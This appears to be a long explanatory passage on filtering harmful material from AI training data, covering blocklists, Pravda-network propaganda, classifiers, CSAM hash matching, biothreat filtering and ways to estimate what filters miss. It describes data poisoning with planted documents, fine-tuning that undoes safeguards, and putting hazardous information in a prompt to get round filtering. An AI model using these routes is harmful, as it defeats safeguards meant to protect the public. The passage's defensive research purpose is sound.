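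A mismatched hash is a weak warning by itself. In LAION-400M, about 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image within five months of release, and none of the few thousand domains that the researchers sampled looked malicious. A mismatch deserves more attention when the domain has also been re-registered since the last check.

### The same text at other addresses

Blocking an address removes one copy of a text, but there may be copies at other addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* lists several reasons why web text repeats: a crawler can reach one page in several ways, sites reuse standard passages such as licences, and people plagiarise.

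Some people copy text to get round a block. Since March 2022, the European Union has banned the distribution of content from several Russian state-controlled outlets. According to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, the Pravda network gets round the sanctions by reusing material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, and has published more than 3.7 million such articles. Axios reports that NewsGuard found the network produces no original content. A developer can easily block the banned outlets' own domains, but their articles can still turn up in a crawl under a domain that isn't on the developer's list.

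Deduplication usually doesn't solve this because it runs after the address filter. When the software looks for near-copies, the blocked page has already been deleted, so there is nothing to compare the surviving copy with. If the crawl contains twenty copies under unlisted domains, deduplication will probably keep one of them.

To detect such copies, a developer has to save fingerprints of the text on blocked pages and compare them with the pages that passed. This requires extracting text from pages that the filter was supposed to discard with little processing, although a sample may be enough. A page that matches nearly word for word is an obvious candidate for removal, and its host is a candidate for review. The comparison will miss translations and most paraphrases.

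Claims from blocked sites also spread through citations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to 162 Pravda-affiliated sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link doesn't bring the cited article's text into a training collection, but the collection may include a sentence that a Wikipedia editor based on that article. The link may also make Common Crawl more likely to visit the linked site. If Common Crawl counts the link when it scores sites, every domain that links to Wikipedia adds at least a half to the Pravda site's score, because it is at most two links away.

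### Subjects that the chosen categories leave out

An adult list sorts sites by whether they show sexual material. Even a complete and correct list can let through racist essays or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The virus instructions might be in a scientific journal, which any sensible category scheme would label as science or education. Adding a category would keep them out only if the developer were willing to lose the rest of the journal.

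Filters can miss propaganda even when whole sites are devoted to it, as in the Pravda network. Those sites look like news sites, and none of the ten categories that the RefinedWeb team chose covers propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, the usual source of training data, found content there from Pravda and from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites. It also found further signs that language models had taken in this content.

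Bergmanis and colleagues tried to close the gap with purpose-made blocklists covering the Pravda network, domains under EU sanctions and sites that the Latvian media regulator had restricted. When they examined the remaining Russian text, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda of the kind the network promotes, from sites that were on none of the lists. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents.

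The size of the network's effect on chatbots' answers is disputed. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), NewsGuard's audit of ten leading chatbots, found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

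In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) instead found little evidence that anyone had manipulated the models they tested. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025). The researchers attribute these references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages.

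The two percentages are hard to compare because NewsGuard tested false claims that the network was known to spread, while Alyukov and colleagues used different prompts on fewer chatbots. They describe their analysis as small-scale, and 13 prompts can't rule out a problem on other subjects. The explanations also overlap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of chatbots that cite Russian state media, notes earlier findings that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. If so, the network's influence would be real but mostly confined to subjects that few other sources cover.

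Neither percentage measures how much of the effect comes from training, because a chatbot with a search tool can find a Pravda article when somebody asks a question, even if its developer filtered the training data perfectly. The Common Crawl audit is better evidence of a gap in address filtering because it shows that the pages are available for training, though it doesn't show how much they change a model. If data voids are the main problem, a developer may achieve more by adding reliable text on neglected subjects than by blocking another hundred domains.

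A category gap is easy to miss because it produces no errors in the filter's log. One way to find gaps is to list every kind of material the collection should exclude and write the relevant category next to each. Any kind without a category is a gap. For the others, the developer can check how many pages each category removed, because an almost empty category gives little more protection than none.

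### Good pages that address filters remove

The causes described so far can also lead filters to exclude harmless pages. A harmless new owner can inherit a listed domain, and one bad blog can get a whole platform listed. People who publish on shared platforms are therefore more likely to be wrongly excluded than people with their own domains. The nurse would avoid some of this risk if she could afford a separate site.

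Banned-word rules can also catch pages by doctors and lawyers, as they caught the nurse's talk, because these writers have to name the things they write about. UT1 labels tetu.com, the French LGBTQI+ magazine, as adult. This is not only a technical error, since some people regard any page about homosexuality as unsuitable for schools. A developer who uses a school's list adopts its maintainers' judgement on such questions.

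There is less evidence about which groups lose the most pages. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning from a study of LAION-400M that, without careful analysis of context, filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences." The warning doesn't include a rate for address filters in particular. The French magazine is a documented case, but one site isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

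Overblocking and missed pages can compound each other's effects. Suppose a blocklist removes sites run by gay people but not general forums where others insult them. The filtered data then gives a more hostile picture of gay people than the web does. A developer who counts only the harmful pages removed would not detect this.

Bergmanis and colleagues faced a hard version of this choice with their Russian text. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine and support for LGBT rights, so they expected most Russian pages on these subjects to take the state's side. This is a reasonable argument for removing the topics, but the same clusters may also contain what critics and gay Russians published despite the law. The researchers acknowledge that such strict filtering risks losing social and cultural nuances, for instance from forums.

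Before filtering the crawl, the operator can easily test the filter on a few hundred sites it should keep, such as sexual-health clinics, LGBTQ magazines, legal advice pages and blogs in smaller languages. If the filter blocks many of them, the operator can inspect the entries responsible. This test only covers communities that somebody thought to include, so the operator should also read a random sample of the removed pages.

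### The case for using lists anyway

People who build address filters know about most of these failures, but they argue that lists remove a lot of material (about six million pages in the RefinedWeb team's sample) with very little computing. The team also considers address rules more neutral than classifiers.

Using a list as a first step makes sense because it avoids extracting and classifying every page of a site that is entirely pornographic. But the number of pages removed is a poor guide to the number left. The six million pages removed could be nearly all the pornography in the sample or only a third of it. The RefinedWeb team showed that models trained on its collection do well on 18 standard tasks, which is good evidence that the filtering did not ruin the text for general use, but those tasks did not measure how much harmful material remained.

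Address filters are only partly neutral towards dialects. They can't penalise a dialect directly, because they don't examine the text of a page. But they can still remove the sites where people write in that dialect, if whoever compiled the list put those sites in the wrong category.

How much it matters that a list is easy to use also depends on the harm. If a developer wants less pornography in a collection, removing most of it achieves most of the goal. With planted material, what remains may still be enough to do the damage, since 1,000 images among some 400 million were enough to change how a model labelled a picture.

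## Checking the content behind the address filter

To find the harmful pages that an address filter misses, software has to examine their text and images. Arnett and colleagues sort the filters used on training text into address lists, word lists and classifiers, and describe drawbacks of each. They also note that few studies have measured how such filtering affects the finished model.

### Word lists

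A word-list filter counts the words on a page that appear in a list. The developer decides how many matches are too many.

The strictest rule deletes any page that contains a listed word. The developers of C4, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, applied this rule with a public list of obscene terms. The ROOTS team removed only text with a high proportion of words typical of pornographic spam. Suppose a transcript of the nurse's school talk runs to 3,000 words, six of which are on the list. C4's rule would delete it, but a rule that allows up to 1% listed words would keep it, because six words are 0.2% of the transcript.

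Once a program has extracted the text, looking up words costs little. Ordinary processors can do it, and many machines can share the work.

A word list misses harmful text written in ordinary vocabulary. A racist essay may contain no slurs, and instructions for growing a dangerous virus mostly use words from a biology textbook. Misspelled words and text in languages the list doesn't cover also get through.

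The good pages it removes mostly use a listed word in another sense or discuss the word itself. Arnett and colleagues often found "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal. They cite earlier studies in which aggressive filtering removed high-quality text and made models worse, and others in which blocking pornography also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

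Adding words to the list catches more harmful pages but also deletes more good ones. *WanJuan-CC* describes a list of 36,289 words. The developers tried to leave out words that would delete too much, expecting to miss some harmful pages and relying on classifiers to find them.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is usually a small model that gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. Developers get people or a larger model to label sample texts as harmful or harmless, then train the small model to reproduce the labels. They run it on every page and discard those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier processes each word together with its neighbours, so it can in principle tell a slur aimed at someone from a slur in a dictionary.

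How well a content classifier works depends heavily on the examples used to train it. The WanJuan-CC team made two classifiers from BERT, a small language model. For toxicity, they used a public set of comments with six labels, such as threat, insult and identity hate, and counted a comment as toxic if it had any of them. For pornography, they took 100,000 pages from sites on a public list of pornographic domains and an equal number of other pages. They ran these through an outside labelling service, kept 60,000, and labelled some by hand as a test set.

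The pornography classifier's training examples therefore came from an address list. This is an easy way to get examples, and it lets a developer look for similar pages on unlisted sites. But the classifier may do worse on the pages where it is most needed. An explicit story on a general forum may look quite different from pages on dedicated sites, which tend to be unmistakable. A test set drawn from the same 60,000 pages would probably not reveal the problem.

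Classifiers do badly on text unlike the text they were trained on. Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier, trained on modern web text, over a collection of old books and newspapers. It gave higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words like "fear" and "army". Many of the texts were scans, and scanning errors also make toxicity classifiers less accurate.

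So the researchers trained their own classifier, Celadon. They used Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, to rate two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They picked Llama because its ratings came closest to their own. GPT-3.5 tended to rate toxicity too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate it too high and refused more often than the others. The comparison used only about 15 passages rated by people, a small sample on which to base two million labels. All the models they tested were most sensitive to violence, so a plain account of a battle could easily score higher than it should.

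Arnett and colleagues also propose keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and having a model rewrite the worst ones, instead of deleting them. This preserves more of a scarce collection, but a rewritten editorial from 1880 is no longer good evidence of what people thought at the time.

A classifier needs far more computing per page than a word lookup, and larger models need more. OpenAI's 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard describes a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. On one moderation test, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.9%, against 79.8% for OpenAI's much more general GPT-5. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and need a lot of computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. For billions of pages, it makes more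 sense to label examples with the large model and train a small one on them to do the filtering.

### The layers in WanJuan-CC

WanJuan-CC, from 2024, is a useful early example of combining these filters. The team started with about 68 billion English documents from Common Crawl, extracted the text, removed badly formatted pages and deleted near-duplicates. Then they applied four safety filters: a blocklist of about 13 million domains, the word list, the toxicity classifier and the pornography classifier. They deleted every page that any of the four flagged.

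This left 2.22 trillion tokens. Two more classifiers, for advertising and badly written text, reduced the collection to 1 trillion. Of the four Common Crawl collections the team compared, only WanJuan-CC used classifiers for both toxicity and pornography.

The team applied its domain list late, after deduplication, so it gave up the main saving of an address filter. This order can also remove good text. When the software found copies of a page, it prioritized the one from the most recent crawl. If the most recent copy of a harmless article was on a blocked domain, deduplication deleted the copy on the reputable site, and the domain list then deleted the remaining copy.

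### Removing hazardous biology

Hazardous technical knowledge is harder to separate from ordinary text than pornography is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can filter out this knowledge and whether the resulting model continues to lack it.

They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer of such a model can't monitor its use or recall the copies. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training that teach the model to withhold or suppress what it has learned, but people can typically undo them with a few hundred steps of further training, known as fine-tuning.

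The researchers tested for weapons knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in. The questions cover subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

Their filter had two stages:

1. A word list. A large language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents that the benchmark's creators had collected. Software then searched the training data for documents with two or more of these terms. About 92% of the documents passed and needed no further check.
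2. A classifier. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a newer relative of BERT, on 198,184 documents. These included hazardous and ordinary biology texts labelled by experts, and general texts labelled by a language model. The classifier reviewed only the documents that the word list had flagged, and it could clear them.

The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia processors. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training a model did.

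The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of mostly web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. The models differed in their filtering:

| Model | Main training text | Final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No filter | No filter |
| Strong filter | Word list alone; 8.42% of documents removed | Word list alone; 9.36% removed |
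| Weak filter | Word list alone; 8.42% removed | Word list, then classifier; 4.96% removed and replaced |

Even the "weak" filter used the word list alone for the main training text. In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged, so by that measure a word list used alone removes almost as much acceptable text as hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this loss because they preferred removing too much to missing hazardous text.

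The filtered models did poorly on the biothreat questions, and the filter worked about as well as the best existing safeguards applied after training. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but that doesn't show how much ordinary virology knowledge a model loses, which would matter to anyone building a medical assistant.

The filtered models also resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the other safeguards withstood. This is probably because ordinary safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the model, so an attacker only has to restore access to it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

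But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. A developer who filters virology out of the training data and then gives the model an open search tool therefore loses much of the filter's benefit.

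These results may not generalise. The models were small, and the team trained the baseline only until it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. A larger model might work out more from the text left after filtering. The word list also came from documents assembled by the people who wrote the test, so the filter targeted much the same topics as the questions. It would probably work less well on hazards those documents don't mention.

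Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. On a test of harmful knowledge, accuracy above random guessing fell by 33%, while the models kept their useful abilities. On four-option questions, for instance, where guessing gets 25% correct, a fall from 40% to 35% would count as a reduction of a third. This suggests that filtering can remove some hazardous knowledge without general damage, but a model with such a reduction still has most of the hazardous knowledge it would otherwise have learned.

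### Hash matching

Hash matching checks a collection for illegal images that somebody has already found. After specialists confirm that an image is illegal, software turns it into a short fingerprint, or hash, and a child-protection organisation shares a list of these hashes instead of the pictures. The developer computes a hash for each image in the collection and looks for it in the list.

For CSAM, developers mostly use perceptual hashes, which depend on how a picture looks. Resizing a picture changes its perceptual hash only a little, whereas it completely changes a cryptographic hash, the kind LAION-400M's maintainers published. Hive's vendor documentation, *CSAM Detection*, describes a service that compares an image's hash with an index of known material and returns every match with a distance, a number that shows how different the two files are. The developer has to decide how large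 a distance still counts as a match. A high limit catches heavily edited copies but may also match unrelated pictures.

Developers can use existing tools for all of this. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Meta's PDQ for matching, YouTube's CSAI Match for videos, and hash lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers eligible small businesses a matching service that takes little expertise to set up.

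Hash matching can't find a new image, because nobody has confirmed it and added its hash. A photograph taken yesterday gets through, and so does a newly generated AI image. NCMEC has a list for AI-generated CSAM, but it too covers only images that somebody has found.

Hash matching wrongly removes few images, since a close match with a confirmed file is strong evidence. Most errors probably come from a wrong entry in the list or a distance limit set too high. Matching also takes little computation, so software can check each image as it arrives, before anyone adds it to a collection. The developer has already downloaded the image by then, so it is wise to get legal advice in advance on whether to report a match and what to do with the file.

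### Image classifiers, and OpenAI's CSAM classifier

An image classifier can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. The software turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its visual features. A trained model then turns the embedding into a score. Hive's CSAM service deletes the original image once it has the embedding, so that it doesn't store illegal material.

Running a classifier takes more computation than hashing, and the result is less certain. A hash match means that an image is very probably a copy of a confirmed one. A high classifier score means only that the image resembles the examples, so a classifier could wrongly flag a medical photograph of a child. Companies often use both methods. OpenAI uses hash matching for known CSAM and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for new CSAM among the files people upload to its products.

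Until recently, outsiders had little idea how well CSAM classifiers worked, because their makers didn't publish test results. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limitations. NCMEC helped develop the classifier and gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and test it.

The classifier gives each image a risk score so that reviewers can look at the most suspicious ones first. It has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A small team that wants to clean an image collection may not qualify.

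El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags as new CSAM in a test on images from actual use. OpenAI also compared the classifier with the company's existing tool, but news outlets describe the result differently. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that reviewers would have 48% fewer images to check and would find about the same number of abusive images. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports 48% fewer false flags.

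Business Standard's version fits the arithmetic better. Both outlets also report that the new tool's flags are about twice as likely to be correct. If the tool finds the same number of abusive images with 52 flags for every 100 before, the share of correct flags rises by a factor of 1.9. If only the false flags had fallen by 48%, that share would have risen only from 57% to the current 72%, which is far from doubling. "48% fewer" and "twice as likely" are therefore the same finding stated in two ways.

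In the test reported in OpenAI's model card, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). It missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images tagged as showing Black people as it did for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and want it to investigate the cause. They expect similar gaps in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check because those companies don't publish comparable figures.

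OpenAI stresses that people must still review the results. A company that checks uploads can do this, but a developer with billions of crawled images hardly can. The 72% may not apply to a crawl, because precision depends on how common the harmful images are. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. If one in 1,000 of ten million images were abusive, it would flag 8,500 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. If one in 100,000 were abusive, it would flag 85 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in thirteen flags would be correct.

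### The order of the stages

Developers usually run the check that needs the least computing first, so that later checks have less to process. For text, they generally apply the address list, then extract the text, then apply the word list and the classifier. For images, they apply the address list before downloading, then use hash matching, a classifier for what remains and, where possible, human review. Removing duplicates before running a classifier also saves computing, but developers should apply the address list before choosing which copy to keep, to avoid the loss described for WanJuan-CC.

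How the stages combine matters at least as much. The WanJuan-CC team deleted a page if any filter flagged it. In their two-stage version, O'Brien and colleagues removed a document only if both the word list and the classifier flagged it. If each filter alone catches 90% of harmful pages and their errors are independent, deleting on either flag catches 99%, while requiring both catches 81%. In practice, the same evasive wording may get past both filters, which would bring the two figures closer together.

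Deleting every page that either filter flags combines the wrongful removals of both. If a page is deleted only when both filters flag it, the classifier can keep pages that the word list flagged by mistake. But the classifier then checks only the pages that the word list flags, so the list has to be broad. This is why *Deep Ignorance* could use a term as common as "pathogen", while WanJuan-CC had to keep such words off its list.

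### Choosing a threshold

A classifier only produces scores, so somebody has to decide which score is high enough to remove a page. The usual method is to take a random sample of the pages that the classifier will process, label them by hand, and count what each possible threshold would remove. These invented figures are for a sample of 10,000 pages, 200 of them harmful:

| Remove pages scoring above | Harmful pages removed | Good pages removed | Recall | Precision |
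|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 90 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 190 | 760 | 95% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 60 more harmful pages, along with 80 good ones. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes only 30 more harmful pages, along with another 670 good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. For rude comments it probably isn't, since a few more of them will hardly make a model worse. For instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, a developer may well accept the loss, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

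The developer has to draw the sample from the pages that reach the classifier after the earlier filters. If the sample comes from known pornographic sites and Wikipedia, almost any threshold will look good. When harmful pages are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to compare thresholds, so the developer has to label extra high-scoring pages and correct for the oversampling in the calculation.

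A single threshold may not suit the whole collection. For example, if a classifier gives clean Latvian pages higher scores than clean English ones, the threshold could remove too much Latvian text. The developer can find such problems by calculating recall and precision separately for each language and for groups such as those in OpenAI's model card. If the text is legal, the developer can store the scores with the pages, much as the OSCAR 22.01 team kept its adult labels, and change the threshold later without rerunning the classifier.

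## Measuring how much harmful material gets through

A filter's log shows which pages it removed, but not which harmful pages it missed. Developers can't read a billion pages to count the misses, so they have to estimate the number from samples of the pages that passed or by comparing filters.

### Why the number of removed pages is a poor guide

A hypothetical collection of 1 billion pages with a prevalence of 0.5%, meaning that 0.5% of the pages are harmful by the developer's definition, contains 5 million harmful pages. A filter with 90% recall catches 4.5 million of them and leaves 500,000. One with 99% recall leaves 50,000.

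Now suppose the developer knows only that the filter removed 6 million pages and that three quarters of them were harmful, so it caught 4.5 million harmful pages. In the collection just described, the filter missed 500,000. The log would look the same if the collection had contained 20 million harmful pages, but the filter would then have missed 15.5 million and its recall would have been under 23%.

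Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. If the same blocklist removes fewer pages from this month's crawl than from last month's, the web may contain less harmful material, or the list may be out of date.

Benchmark scores don't help much either. Gowtham and colleagues compared versions of their FLUX pipeline by how many tokens each kept and how well a small model trained on those tokens did on standard tests. The final version dropped C4's list of obscene words and relied on rules that delete individual lines. It kept 27.2 billion tokens, up from 21.0 billion in the previous version, and the test score rose from 44.68 to 45.45. Like RefinedWeb's test results, these scores are evidence of the text's general quality, not of how much pornography is left in it.

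### Random samples

To estimate recall, a developer needs a random sample of the removed pages and another of the pages that passed. In the invented collection, reviewers read 1,000 of the 6 million removed pages and judge 750 harmful, for an estimate of 4.5 million harmful pages removed. They read 10,000 of the 994 million pages that passed and find five harmful ones, for an estimate of about 500,000 harmful pages missed. The estimated recall is 4.5 million divided by 5 million, or 90%.

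Five pages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 160,000 to 1.2 million, so recall could be between about 80% and 97%.

Often the reviewers find nothing. Suppose they read 3,000 random pages from a filtered collection of 1 billion and every one is harmless. If 0.1% of the collection were harmful, each page would have a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 3,000 were harmless would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher prevalence would make that result even less likely. The developer can therefore treat 0.1% as a 95% upper bound on the share of harmful pages. For any clean sample of *n* pages, the bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large samples.

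In a billion pages, 0.1% is 1 million. So the clean sample supports a claim that the collection probably has fewer than a million harmful pages, which is a long way from having none. To support a stronger claim, the reviewers have to read more. These figures assume a billion pages and 30 seconds for each page read:

| To rule out more than this many harmful pages | Clean pages needed in the sample | Reading time |
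|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 50,000 | 60,000 | 500 hours |
| 250 | 12,000,000 | 100,000 hours |

The bound applies to the collection as a whole. If the 3,000 pages are spread evenly over 30 languages, each language gets 100, and finding nothing harmful in the 100 Latvian pages shows only that the harmful share of the Latvian text is probably below 3%.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harmful pages are rare. Suppose one page in 2,000 is harmful, and a reviewer wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless pages, such as the nurse's talk on sex education. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the reviewer will mark about 15 as harmful when only five are. A colleague can recheck those 15 in a few minutes, but overlooked harmful pages are harder to correct for, because finding them would mean rereading the other 9,985. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the harmful pages, an upper bound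 of 0.1% on the share of harmful pages must rise to 0.125%.

### Targeted samples for rare material

Reading 12 million pages would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, so developers searching for rare material need to look where they are most likely to find it. They can pick pages with high classifier scores, pages from new hosts, or pages in a language the blocklist covers poorly.

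Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gives high scores to 1 million of the billion pages that passed the address filter. Reviewers read 1,000 of the high-scoring pages and find 300 harmful ones. They also read 2,000 of the remaining 999 million pages and find no harmful ones.

The developer has to scale up each group separately, because high-scoring pages make up a third of what the reviewers read but only a thousandth of the collection. Adding the two samples together would give 300 harmful pages in 3,000 and wrongly suggest that 10% of the collection is harmful. Thirty per cent of the million high-scoring pages is 300,000. For the rest, finding no harmful pages in a sample of 2,000 gives an upper bound of 0.15%, or about 1.5 million pages. The total is therefore between roughly 300,000 and 1.8 million harmful pages.

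If nearly all the harmful pages have high scores, a random sample of 3,000 pages would have contained about one of them. The targeted sample contained 300, enough to see what sort of sites they come from and to repair the filter. But it hardly changes the upper end of the range, which depends almost entirely on the low-scoring pages. Those may include kinds of harmful pages missing from the classifier's training examples.

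A developer can also run known harmful pages through the filters and count how many pass. This takes little time and gives the recall for pages of that kind, meaning the share that the filters catch. How useful the result is depends on the test pages. If they come from the same public blocklist that the filter uses, recall will be close to 100% no matter how many harmful pages outside the list get through.

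### Comparing two filters

When two filters check the same collection, the overlap in what they flag gives another estimate of how much both missed. Biologists estimate wild animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose filter A finds 8,000 harmful pages, filter B finds 5,000, and 4,000 of these are the same pages. Reviewers have confirmed all of them. (The numbers are invented.) Filter B found 4,000 of A's 8,000 pages, or half. If B finds half of all harmful pages, then its 5,000 are half of the total, and the total is 10,000. As a formula:

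total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 8,000 × 5,000 / 4,000 = 10,000

Together the filters found 8,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 9,000 different pages, so they missed about 1,000.

The calculation assumes that a page that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. This is usually false for web filters. An explicit story in Latvian on a general forum could get past both an English word list and a classifier trained on English pornographic sites. The next table adds 10,000 hard pages like this to the 10,000 easy ones above, and each filter catches only a tenth of the hard pages.

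| | Harmful pages | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pages | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Hard pages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 8,100 |
| All pages | 20,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 4,100 | 9,100 |

The developer can't tell easy pages from hard ones and has only the totals for A, B and both. The formula gives 9,000 × 6,000 / 4,100, or about 13,200 harmful pages, but there are actually 20,000. By this estimate the filters missed about 2,300 pages, when they really missed four times that many. If each filter caught none of the hard pages, the estimate would be even worse. The counts would be exactly those of the first example, and nothing would show the developer that another 10,000 pages existed.

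The estimate can also be too high if the filters look for different kinds of pages. If A lists pornographic domains and B looks for explicit posts on forums, for instance, they will rarely find the same page. This error is probably less common, because developers often build one filter with the help of another. The WanJuan-CC team, for example, trained its pornography classifier on pages from a list of pornographic domains. When the filters share a source, a language or a training set, it is safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A random sample, where feasible, can replace filter B, because the chance of drawing a page doesn't depend on whether A caught it.

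### Measuring CSAM without looking at it

These methods all need people to look at the material they are counting. With CSAM, that can be a crime. Creating, possessing or distributing such images, including those made by AI, is illegal in the UK, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A developer therefore can't just take 3,000 pictures from a crawl, or 1,000 that a classifier has flagged, and ask staff to sort them. Few organisations have a licence to search for this material. The Internet Watch Foundation is one, according to the campaign group CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025).

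Hash lists make it possible to detect known abuse images without a reviewer looking at them. British police keep a database of abuse images found in investigations, with millions of unique files. According to the factsheet, border officers can scan a phone for these files in about 15 seconds. If the scan finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the picture.

Matching an image collection against a child-protection organisation's hash list similarly gives a developer only a minimum count, because the list contains only known images. If the software finds 40 matches, the collection probably has about 80 abuse images if the list covers half of those on the web, or about 400 if it covers a tenth. The developer can't work out the coverage from the matches alone. A classifier could serve as the second filter in a two-filter estimate, with an authorised body confirming its flags. But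 if the classifier was trained on the same past cases that fill the hash list, both will tend to miss the same new images.

Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, will require certain online services to use automated tools to identify previously unknown CSAM. The duties should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. They apply to what users share on these services, so they would not by themselves require anyone to check a training collection.

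### Whether UK law lets authorised testers do the work

Testing an image generator raises a similar legal problem. Testers have to try to produce illegal images to learn whether the safeguards work, and they create such an image if the safeguards fail. *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records speakers in the House of Lords raising the risk of prosecution. The government had announced an amendment that month that would let "authorised testers" examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

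The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect that June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act lets the Secretary of State create defences through regulations and choose who may use them, but it did not itself authorise any testers. A company that wants this protection has to check that the regulations are in force and obtain its own authorisation.

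Even an authorised tester might not be covered for an audit of training data. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, presents the change as a way to test AI models for extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent and CSAM. The factsheet's example is a test of what an image generator can do. Searching a billion stored pictures for illegal ones is a different activity, so a developer shouldn't assume that the defence covers it. For now, it is more realistic to use hash lists and leave confirmation to a body that already has permission.

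The Act also makes it riskier to hold some pornography involving adults. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports that it is now an offence in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images, such as realistic images of strangulation. This applies even to files saved before the law changed, including those in cloud storage. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) provides a defence for someone with a legitimate reason to possess such an image, and another for someone who had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was. A developer with billions of unexamined pictures might be able to use the second defence, but only until a reviewer opens a sample. An audit may well be a legitimate reason, but the relevant section doesn't define the phrase, so it would be sensible to take legal advice before sampling starts.

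### How many missed documents it takes to poison a model

The acceptable number of missed pages depends on how those pages can affect a model. A few thousand rude comments among a billion pages will hardly change it, but a few hundred planted documents might change it noticeably.

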